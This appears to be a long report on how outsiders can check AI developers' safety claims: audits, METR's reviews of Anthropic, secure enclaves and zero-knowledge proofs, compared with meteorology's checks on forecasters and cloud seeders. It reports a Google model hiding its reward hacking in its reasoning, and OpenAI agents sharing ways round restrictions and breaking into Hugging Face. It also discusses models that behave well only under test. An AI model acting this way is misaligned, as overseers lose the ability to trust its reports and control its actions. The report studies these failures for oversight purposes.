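Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut that the developers did not intend. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized such shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. This also taught the model not to write about shortcuts.

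Cheng quotes figures from Google's longer report showing that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training. Features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of unmentioned hacks rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking were about as frequent at the end as at the start.

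To see how this would look to someone who counted only the shortcuts that the model mentioned, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 solutions were shortcuts at the start, and that shortcuts increased by the same 26% as the suspicious features:

| Per 1,000 solutions | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
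| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

The visible count would fall by about 10% while the real one rose by 26%. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would be misled even more, because those words became 61% less frequent. The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere. But they show that training can make a model's record look better while its behaviour gets worse.

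Public incident counts can mislead in the same way, because they depend on both how many incidents happen and what share of them outsiders notice. If a developer's agents caused 200 incidents one year and outsiders noticed 10%, the public record would show 20. If the agents caused 300 the next year but concealed them better, so that outsiders noticed only 5%, the record would show 15.

A developer that searches its logs thoroughly and reports what it finds may appear more dangerous than one that never looks. OpenAI's record looked much worse in October 2026 than in July because the company and outside researchers had looked harder. Much of the newly reported activity had taken place in May and June.

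### Unreleased models and near misses

A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident. Testing every model on the market would have missed it, and outsiders learned what it could do only because it broke into another company.

Unreleased models may now matter more than the public ones. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story, but it is not a survey, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a journalist. Outsiders cannot test the models to see whether the employees are right.

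If a developer keeps a model private, customers can't misuse it, but the model could still do harm during training or testing, and outsiders have no chance to find its problems. A developer that stops releasing its strongest models could therefore have fewer public incidents even if those models are more dangerous than any before them.

Outsiders also don't see most near misses, when something goes wrong but does no serious harm. On May 12, for example, one of OpenAI's agents left a note for other agents in a storage system meant to supply them with software. The note grew into a message board where agents shared ways to get round restrictions. In late May, an internal team noticed some of this activity, as well as unauthorised internet access. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not understand its significance. They had the system rebuilt and restarted the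 tests, and by July 11 the agents were inside Hugging Face's servers.

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI missed several such signs. OpenAI had software that could monitor its models' reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company later estimated that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

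The first note appeared the same day RubyGems stopped new sign-ups. RubyGems didn't know OpenAI had evidence that its agents were communicating without permission, and OpenAI didn't know RubyGems had evidence that somebody was flooding its site. If OpenAI had reported the near miss, even without explaining how it trained the agents, RubyGems might have recognised its attacker in weeks.

### Testimony from people who leave

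Former employees can describe things that leave no public trace, such as whether a company rushed its tests or ignored a warning, so their accounts are among the few outside checks on a company's claim that it followed its own policy. Former employees can also describe internal models, although confidentiality agreements may limit the details.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026 after three and a half years. He had led the work on the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an October 3 essay in *The Atlantic*, he wrote that the company's "culture is broken". OpenAI releases systems, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson's main argument was that "this approach, by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee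 Resigns* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's account of the essay. He thought the failures were growing as the systems became more capable, and wanted AI companies to have the layers of backup found in nuclear power plants and busy airports.

Robinson also wrote that he and his colleagues were so busy "sprinting" that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes. He had never met a colleague with experience in aircraft safety or running nuclear reactors. He called the industry's measures of how well AI systems match human values "coarse". This last criticism applies directly to claims about models' tendencies, which Robinson himself had to write up.

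OpenAI did not directly answer the point about culture. Pusateri said the company was strengthening security in its research and testing environments, improving its monitoring and working more with outside evaluators. He added that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI had already announced a pause in some of its training in August, which supports his statement. But outsiders cannot see what would have made the company pause earlier, or how it decided when to resume.

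Robinson's account is hard to use to test any particular safety claim because, as quoted, he does not name a system card that was wrong or a threshold that OpenAI ignored. He worked in one part of a large company and may not have seen precautions elsewhere. He also acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, which is a reason to expect a polished case but does not make the case false. He wrote that the decision to speak out was his alone.

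The number of critics who leave is weak evidence too. Suppose one in a thousand employees at even a careful company resigns each year and publicly criticises its approach to safety. A company with 5,000 employees would have about five such critics a year. Robinson's resignation is more informative than one picked at random because he knew from his job how OpenAI prepared its safety reports. To follow up his criticism, an outsider could ask OpenAI how long staff had to write each report between the last test and the launch, and whether anyone had asked for more time.

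## Assessments by outsiders with confidential access

An outsider would need OpenAI's internal records to find out whether its staff had enough time to write their safety reports. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish these records, but it could show them to someone who promised to keep them confidential. That person could also question the staff, then tell the public what they concluded. Forecasters with secret methods could have done the same. Piers Corbyn, for example, could have explained his solar technique to a few physicists under a confidentiality agreement, and they could then have told his customers whether the physics made sense.

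The public would still have to trust the checker. For that to be better than trusting the developer, the checker must see enough to catch a mistake and be free to report it.

### What an audit would examine

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI auditing, which they define as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of each company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Frontier systems are general-purpose ones no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would need secure access to a lot of private information.

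Brundage and colleagues think audits would still be necessary if developers published more. Some information has to stay confidential, and much of the rest would mean little to readers without the expertise to interpret it. They also expect public information to become less useful, because developers may keep dangerous systems for internal use and more capable models may deceive the people testing them. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from more audits. But the Hugging Face incident supports their argument, since an unreleased model was mainly responsible.

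They also warn against treating a correct finding about one part of a company as a finding about all of it. An auditor might confirm that a public chatbot is well protected while the company also runs a research model with fewer safeguards. The company might change the chatbot's settings a week later. The chatbot's safeguards also do little against a thief who can copy the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from a research server, because the stolen copy would run without those safeguards.

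Not every audit needs to be equally thorough, so the proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, including its written reasoning and its behaviour with some filters off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models | $300,000–$600,000 |
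| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; records of decisions and computer use; staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any process or decision, as it happens | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
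| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus the hardware itself, with unannounced inspections by several teams | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's word for anything they can't test. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. AAL-4 is for situations where each side expects the other to cheat, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

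An AAL-2 audit could miss problems largely because the auditor checks only a sample of the tests. Suppose a company has run 100 tests and misreported five. An auditor who reruns ten, chosen at random, has about a 42% chance of including at least one of the five. Raising that chance to 95% would take 45 reruns. These odds hold only if the company doesn't know in advance which tests the auditor will choose.

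An audit can go out of date within days or weeks because developers change their systems often. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to specify the model version and safeguards it covers, and to lapse when these change significantly. There is no agreement yet on how large a change counts as significant.

### What the companies are willing to show

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three jobs that outsiders can do. They can check the developer's own tests, examine the model with their own methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. Supplying expertise may improve the developer's tests, but it gives the public little independent evidence, because an expert who designs a test, such as a biologist, has not checked the developer's conclusion.

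Outsiders can check a developer's tests by running them again, which the Forum considers especially useful when a result is close to a danger threshold. They can also check whether a test measures the right thing. For example, a model that answers questions about pathogens correctly may still be unable to help anyone build a weapon. Outsiders can also review the whole argument from test results to safety claim. The Forum warns that such a review usually relies on documents, which describe how safeguards are meant to work and may not show how well they work in practice.

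The Forum's members want to decide when to bring in outsiders and how much those outsiders may examine. The Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors the data and the weights at AAL-3. They also want auditors to be able to widen an investigation, and to assume the worst if a company refuses access without a good reason.

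The main disagreement is about who decides what information is necessary. A developer that already believes its model is safe may see no need to show assessors the records that would prove it wrong. But every extra person with access could leak something. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is a small number for thousands of companies over two decades, although some incidents probably went unreported. Developers can reduce the risk of leaks by having assessors work on site and recording which files they open.

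### Checking whether a company followed its policy

Homewood and colleagues focus on the narrower question of whether a company is following its own safety framework. They call checking this a compliance review, as opposed to an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough. A company that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass a compliance review and fail an adequacy review.

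Without confidential access, outsiders have few ways to check a developer's claim that it complies with its policy, since the evidence is mostly in internal emails, meeting notes and staff memories. A reviewer with access can compare this evidence with the policy. Employees may also tell the reviewer about problems they have not mentioned to senior managers, or they may keep quiet because they fear retaliation or own shares in the company. Private interviews and whistleblower protections can help employees speak openly.

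Vague promises are harder to check. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's policy, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before making certain decisions. Anthropic complies with this whether or not it consults anyone. If the policy specified when the company had to consult an expert, a reviewer could check whether it did. Frequent policy changes also make reviewing harder, because an annual reviewer has to match each decision to the version in force at the time.

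Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer and find that none has every skill needed. The large accounting firms know how to check compliance and protect secrets but have little experience of frontier AI, while organisations such as METR have the opposite strengths. For the most thorough review, Homewood and colleagues suggest that an accounting firm work with specialists to examine technical systems as well as documents, and that the AI company publish a summary. In the most basic version, the company would announce only that a review had taken place. Outsiders would learn almost nothing from this, because a company that failed could make the same announcement as one that passed.

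### What METR found at Anthropic and other companies

METR has published several reviews based on private information, mostly about Anthropic. In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here meant harmful actions that a model took on its own and that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low, and asked METR to comment on the argument and on the passages Anthropic planned to remove from the public version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the next ten weeks.

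METR read the full draft, an internal critique of it and some sample data from Anthropic's tests. It also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misconduct in its reasoning, the kind of penalty that taught Google's model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Anthropic first replied that the amount of such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. If METR had not asked, the public version would probably have been wrong on this point, and readers would have had no way to tell.

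METR agreed that the risk was low, but still had three significant and nine minor objections, down from six and 17 in an earlier version of its review. It thought Anthropic had been too confident in ruling out the possibility that the model behaved well only because it recognised tests. METR judged the redactions small and reasonable. It wanted to check whether Anthropic's answers were true by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but managed to speak to only one before publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

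In the next case, a reviewer agreed with a developer's conclusion but rejected the evidence for it. In February 2026 Anthropic claimed that its model Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

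METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with Anthropic's survey of its employees. The lowest answer available was a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%. Five of the 16 participants did not initially choose it. Anthropic contacted those five for clarification, then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. Following up only on worrying answers was likely to make the result more reassuring. METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

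METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research. The public record was therefore stronger evidence for the claim than the private survey. METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result and wrote a second version of its review to reflect this. It published both versions (METR, 2026), so readers can see what Anthropic originally got wrong.

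For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR was given access by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down. OpenAI's agents started their message board about two months after the period METR assessed. This was the kind of behaviour METR was worried about, though not necessarily a rogue deployment by its definition.

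Governments assess models too. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million, while METR has fewer than about 50 people in total. Governments can also use classified knowledge about weapons. But they have usually published little about these tests, so outsiders seldom learn how serious the problems were.

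### Deeper access and heavier redaction

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access". The team would see information that Anthropic considered too sensitive to publish, and METR would publish its conclusions. A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), reported that six METR staff received company computers, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic had no veto over their risk analysis.

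METR had already begun studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. A large speedup would leave less time to notice problems, and Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for such a speedup. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

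METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One source of uncertainty was which models to compare. Scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from other developers.

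Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the overall estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could help other developers move faster, which is a serious reason in a study of how fast AI is advancing. METR could still list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. But it wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same access might have reached a different estimate.

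In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but readers without access could not tell how close the figure was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

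### Proving a test result without revealing the model

Redaction would matter less if a developer could prove a result without showing anyone the evidence. This is possible for some narrow claims, such as a model's score on a test. One method uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. A test could work like this:

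1. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of its model, and the tester publishes one of the test. Both sides agree on a short program that will run the test and release only the score.
2. The chip loads the program into the enclave. It then produces a signed statement with the program's fingerprint, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. Each side checks the signature and confirms that the enclave holds the program they agreed on.
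4. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the tester sends in the encrypted questions. Only the enclave can unlock them.
5. The program checks both files against their published fingerprints, runs the test, signs the score and deletes the files.

Because the developer never sees the questions, it can't train the next model on them. The tester never sees the model, and a whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits of information, far too little to reveal anything important about how the model works.

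The chip runs the model at close to normal speed, so the main difficulty is engineering. The largest models run on many chips at once, and the protection has to cover all of them. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips with software from OpenMined, a nonprofit. The trial covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

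An enclave also needs protection from its owner. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from machines with Intel and AMD processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a developer has in its own data centre. Running the test in a building that neither side controls would reduce this risk.

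Even if the enclave works perfectly, the signed score proves only that a particular model got that score on a particular test. Customers may be using a different model, or the same one with different safeguards. The test may be a poor measure of danger, or the model may have detected that it was being tested. The developer may have run the test ten times and published the best score, unless the program keeps a public count of its runs. The score also doesn't cover models that the developer never put into the enclave.

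A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip. The developer publishes a code that commits it to one set of model weights, then attaches a mathematical proof to each answer. Anyone can use the proof to check that the answer came from those weights, without learning what they are. Producing the proofs takes far more computing than producing the answers. The 2024 zkLLM paper reports that a proof for a model with 13 billion weights took just under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 10,000 test questions would take about 104 days on one machine, and leading models are much larger. The developer also normally has to see the questions to produce the proofs, so this method doesn't keep the test secret.

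Neither method could have revealed the mistake in Anthropic's survey. An enclave could have proved that the company counted the answers correctly, but someone still had to notice that one answer was missing and that the lowest option was too broad.

### Who pays and who chooses the assessor

Financial auditors are normally paid by the companies they audit, and auditors missed enormous frauds at Enron and Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues fear that AI auditors would similarly go easy on their clients. In other industries, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. To stay within 15%, an auditor would need at least seven clients that pay equally, and few companies build frontier models. The money could instead come from insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence about which would work best and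 did not choose one.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn study, apart from free use of its models, but it still depends on Anthropic for access. In its report on the four companies, METR acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible" nor very relevant to the main assessment, and that it pushed back only on redactions it considered important. These choices may have been reasonable, but METR made them partly to preserve its relationships with the companies.

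Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and that its authority means little because Anthropic can take it away. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

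The best reply to Gyges is that METR has published findings that Anthropic would not have wanted, including the error in the survey and the threshold that Anthropic may have crossed. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would also exclude many of the people who understand these systems, because only a few hundred work full-time on such assessments. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which lead auditors would own no shares in the company and people who had recently worked there could help only with narrow technical questions. This would deal with the conflicts of interest, but a company could still withdraw access unless a law required audits.

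Anthropic also chose its own reviewer, METR. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors, had the power to request an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so. A review commissioned by the Trust would be more independent than one arranged by management. Standard contracts would also make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient assessor.

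### Deadlines and vetoes

An assessor with only a few weeks before a launch may miss abilities that take longer to bring out, but a longer review may come too late to affect the launch. METR published its review of the automated research section on November 5, almost four months after the date that the August report covered. Anthropic had released two new sets of models in the meantime. METR's answer in its four-company report was to assess each company periodically instead of timing assessments around launches. This gives assessors more time and covers internal models, but a company can still release a model between assessments.

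Companies have also kept some control over what assessors publish:

| METR's assessment | The company's control over publication | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, October 2025 | Review before publication, to protect confidential information | Nothing |
| Automated research, February 2026 report | Redaction and a general veto | Nothing |
| Internal agents at four companies, February–March 2026 | Redaction and a right to withdraw silently | Some supporting details |
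| Misalignment, August 2026 report | Redaction and a general veto | Nothing |
| Speed of AI development, November 2026 | Redaction | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The November assessment drew on the deepest access and was the most heavily redacted. The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was unredacted but relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. An assessor who sees more confidential material can reach a better-informed conclusion but may be able to explain less of it.

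A veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because the assessor may soften a criticism to avoid provoking one. Outsiders can still learn something from a veto if they know a review is under way. Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the February report, so if no review had appeared, people would have had reason to suspect bad news. But companies could withdraw silently from the four-company assessment, so if a fifth company had joined, seen a damaging draft and left, the public would not have known it had taken part.

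## The norms meteorology adopted

Most of the checks meteorologists developed do not require access to a forecaster's method. Professional societies said how far ahead a daily forecast could be useful, and national weather services published scores for their own forecasts. Codes of conduct called for honesty about what meteorologists did not know. Cloud seeding needed other checks because nobody can observe how much rain a seeded cloud would have produced without seeding. Meteorologists therefore wanted evidence of how the seeding worked, and Congress required operators to report what they did.

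### Limits on what a forecaster can claim

The council of the American Meteorological Society, the main professional body for meteorologists in the United States, wrote in its *Statement on Seasonal to Interannual Climate Prediction* (2001) that claims of skilful day-to-day forecasts beyond a week or two "have no scientific basis and are either misinformed or calculated misrepresentations". The World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations agency for weather and climate, approved a similar statement in 2002, which put the limit at about two weeks for the largest weather patterns and a matter of hours for thunderstorms.

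These limits exist because small measurement errors grow, which was also Steve Tracton's objection to AccuWeather's 45-day forecasts. As an invented example, suppose that a temperature error of 0.1°C doubles every two days, and that a forecast is useless once its error reaches 6.4°C. The forecast is then useful for 12 days. Halving the initial error adds only two days, and a useful 90-day forecast would need measurements about 550 billion times more accurate. Even that would not be enough for real weather, because errors overwhelm a forecast after a week or two however small they are at the start, according to the American Meteorological Society.

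An outsider can therefore doubt a daily forecast for 90 days ahead without knowing how the company made it. Any method that starts from today's weather has the same problem, even if the method is secret. To avoid it, the forecaster would have to know about a much longer-lasting influence on the weather, and a customer can reasonably ask what that influence is.

One such influence is El Niño, when the surface of the equatorial Pacific stays unusually warm for months and affects the weather in many parts of the world. Forecasters can use this to predict a season's average conditions, but only as probabilities, like those the Met Office gave for the start of winter in 2010. Piers Corbyn claimed that the sun had a lasting influence too, so chaos theory alone did not refute him. But knowing that an influence makes gales more common over a winter is not enough to predict which days will have them.

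A limit of this kind is only as good as the reasons for it. The US Weather Bureau's old limits, 48 hours around 1900 and five days in 1957, described what its forecasters could do at the time, and later forecasters passed both. By 2002, three-day forecasts of air pressure were as accurate as one-day forecasts had been 20 years earlier. Someone who used either limit to dismiss every seven-day forecast would eventually have been wrong. The 2001 limit is better supported because it rests on theory and experiments with computer models, beginning with work by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz in the 1960s.

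The 2001 statement has since expired, but the society's current advice is similar. The American Meteorological Society (2023) advises people who post forecasts on social media to give less detail for eight or more days ahead than for the coming week. It describes forecasts of specific conditions at that range as "rarely skillful", meaning they are usually no better than persistence or climatology. It also asks forecasters who disagree significantly with an official forecast to explain their reasoning.

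This advice is voluntary, and the society accepts that it may not reflect the practices of companies that serve particular industries, such as energy. Utilities were among the buyers of Corbyn's forecasts.

AI researchers have no theory that sets a similar limit on what a developer can know about its model. The nearest equivalent is the statistical rule of three, by which 3,000 independent trials without a failure cannot show that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. If a developer claims a much lower rate from those trials alone, an outsider can reject the claim without seeing the safeguard.

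### Published scores

National weather services also publish scores for their own forecasts. The Met Office's 2004 web page *How are we doing?* lists several kinds. The Met Office measured itself against corporate targets and scored its daily forecasts of temperature, wind and precipitation for five British cities. It also scored some gale warnings, and for many years it had compared its forecasts of sea-level air pressure with later measurements.

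The gale warnings covered 31 sea areas, but the Met Office scored only four of them: Thames, Lundy, Malin and Fair Isle. Because it named the four areas publicly, it could not quietly switch to four others after a bad year. Readers still could not tell how good the warnings were in the other 27 areas, and forecasters who know which areas are scored may take more care over those. The Met Office could have avoided this by choosing the areas at random after issuing the warnings.

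Scores are easier to compare if everyone calculates them the same way. Suppose two weather services make equally good temperature forecasts, whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5°C. If one service counts a forecast as correct when it is within 2°C and the other when it is within 3°C, they will report success rates of 58% and 77%. The verification guide that the World Meteorological Organization hosts gives standard definitions of the scores, though forecasters can still choose the most flattering one.

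The Met Office could publish all of this without explaining its methods. But it also decided which forecasts to score. The same web page advertises a service called Monthly Outlook but lists no separate score for it, although the Met Office said the listed measures were only some of those it used. Private forecasters were under less pressure to publish anything, which helps explain why Harrabin found no long-term public comparison when he planned the BBC test.

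### Codes of conduct and certification

Professional societies' rules for their members barely address secret methods. The American Meteorological Society's *Code of Conduct* (2024) requires members to base their work on sound scientific principles, disclose financial relationships that might seem to influence their research, and avoid intentionally spreading disinformation. It does not prohibit secret forecasting methods or require members to publish their scores. An earlier version, the *AMS Code of Conduct*, has rules on harassment, the use of the society's seals and research misconduct. It is unclear whether any older code prohibited secret methods.

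A forecaster who keeps their method secret could probably comply with most of the 2024 code. The society defines disinformation as false information deliberately used to mislead people, so a forecaster who sincerely believes in a worthless method is not spreading disinformation. The rule about sound scientific principles looks more useful, but other members may be unable to tell whether a forecaster has broken it if the method is secret.

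The European Meteorological Society's *Code of practice* (2011) comes closer to a rule on methods. It tells people who communicate with the public to avoid "cherry-picking", provide information about uncertainty, make information as open as possible and process it through "transparent data and methods". A forecaster who followed this code could not advertise only successes, as Monbiot accused two British companies of doing. But the code was written for explaining science to the public, particularly on controversial subjects such as climate change, not for selling forecasts. National societies can choose whether to adopt or adapt it.

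Certification lets other meteorologists assess the forecaster directly. The American Meteorological Society awards the title of Certified Consulting Meteorologist to members who have proved their technical knowledge and character to their peers. According to ACM's *Code of Conduct and Ethics for Certified Consulting Meteorologists* (2025), the society tests each candidate individually on professional ethics. ACM, whose consulting members hold the title, reports that a long-serving member of the society's ethics committee called transparency one of the keys to ethical behaviour.

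A client who hires a certified consultant therefore knows that other meteorologists considered that person competent. The certificate is weaker evidence about any particular forecast, since a competent person can still try something that doesn't work. The society controls only the title, so people without it can sell forecasts as long as they don't claim to be certified.

A society can expel members who break its rules. When AccuWeather began issuing 90-day forecasts, a writer for UGA Extension, the University of Georgia's public advice service, stated that in past years such conduct had been "enough to get forecasters kicked out" of the American Meteorological Society. The writer gave no names or dates, so the claim remains unconfirmed. One documented expulsion was unrelated to forecasting. Nolan (2022), in *Atmospheric scientist loses honor, membership over ethics violation*, reported that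 the society had expelled a physicist after an offensive tweet.

### Cloud seeding and the need for physical evidence

Cloud seeders release particles, usually of silver iodide, into clouds that contain liquid water below 0°C. The droplets stay liquid because they have nothing suitable to freeze on. Silver iodide crystals are structured much like ice, so ice forms on them, takes up water from the surrounding droplets and may grow heavy enough to fall as snow or rain.

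A cloud seeder's results are harder to check than a forecaster's. Anyone with a rain gauge can check a forecast of 10 millimetres of rain, but if a seeder claims to have added 1 millimetre to a storm that brought 11, nobody can measure how much would have fallen without seeding. Similarly, if nobody has used an AI developer's model to cause a catastrophe, it is hard to show that the developer's safeguards are the reason.

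By the early 1950s, companies were seeding clouds across much of the American West, and the American Meteorological Society had to take a position on it. *Make It Rain* (Harper, 2017) describes the arguments among the three meteorologists who drafted that position. Henry Harrison, who worked for United Air Lines, worried that strict licensing would shut down sincere pioneers who had no scientific training. Henry Houghton of MIT wanted to keep out quacks, but conceded Harrison's point. Sverre Petterssen of the Air Weather Service asked, "Do we want to license quacks?" A licence might have protected the public from some bad operators, but it could also have made a worthless method look respectable.

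Washington State decided to license cloud seeders. Its Weather Modification Board included two university faculty members and people from agriculture. The board gave meteorologists access to the data seeders provided, so meteorologists could judge seeding on more than the successes companies advertised. A privately funded evaluation shows why this mattered. Irving Krick, who sold both seeding and forecasts, gave $100,000 towards a study by a respected meteorologist, and the association that arranged a discussion of the findings consisted entirely of Krick's clients.

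The federal government began its own evaluation in 1953, when it set up the Advisory Committee on Weather Control. The committee collected data from public and private seeders and delivered its final report at the end of 1957. It concluded that seeding winter clouds over western mountains had increased average precipitation there by 10 to 15%. It found no such increase outside the mountains, although its methods could have missed a small one. It could not judge whether seeding prevented hail, because records of how often hail normally fell were too poor.

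Statisticians objected that the experiments behind this kind of result were not properly randomised, and questioned how seeders had selected storms. If a seeder chooses storms that already look wet, the seeded storms may bring more rain than the others even if the seeding does nothing. Francis Reichelderfer, the head of the Weather Bureau, wrote of an interim report in 1956 that the committee had publicised the good results without "the cases that showed negative results", and asked whether the public was reading "a sales talk or carefully weighted facts".

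Reichelderfer had dismissed weather control from the beginning, so he was not a neutral critic. But he was right that people would exaggerate a limited finding. Almost forty years later, Krick's obituary in the Los Angeles Times said the committee had certified seeding "as effective", without mentioning winter clouds or western mountains.

The committee had also looked for physical evidence. It found that silver iodide from generators on the ground could form ice crystals in suitable clouds and remained effective up to thirty miles away, but that the crystals alone were not enough to produce rain or snow. This evidence supported one step of the seeders' theory but not the next, which no one could have learned from the rainfall statistics.

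The American Meteorological Society later made this kind of evidence a condition for believing the statistics. Its *Planned and Inadvertent Weather Modification* (1998) accepted that there was statistical evidence of a seasonal increase of about 10% in precipitation from mountain clouds, but noted that nobody had fully documented the causes. Its *Planned Weather Modification through Cloud Seeding* (2010) said that any statistical assessment "must be accompanied by physical evaluation" to confirm that the seeding had caused the result through a well-understood chain of events.

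Geerts and Rauber (2022), in *Glaciogenic Seeding of Cold-Season Orographic Clouds to Enhance Precipitation*, explain why statistics alone had settled so little about cloud seeding. Researchers ran many randomised experiments between the 1960s and the 1980s. Other researchers later criticised some of them for selecting data, or for choosing the unseeded comparison area after seeing the results. Even the well-designed experiments were too short to detect the small effect of seeding amid the large natural variation in precipitation.

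The number of storms needed is easy to estimate. Suppose seeding adds 10% to an average storm, and natural differences between storms have a standard deviation of 50% of the average. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about this many seeded storms:

16 × (50/10)² = 400

They also need 400 unseeded storms for comparison. If a mountain range has 20 suitable storms a year, the experiment will take 40 years. If seeding adds only 5%, it will take 160 years.

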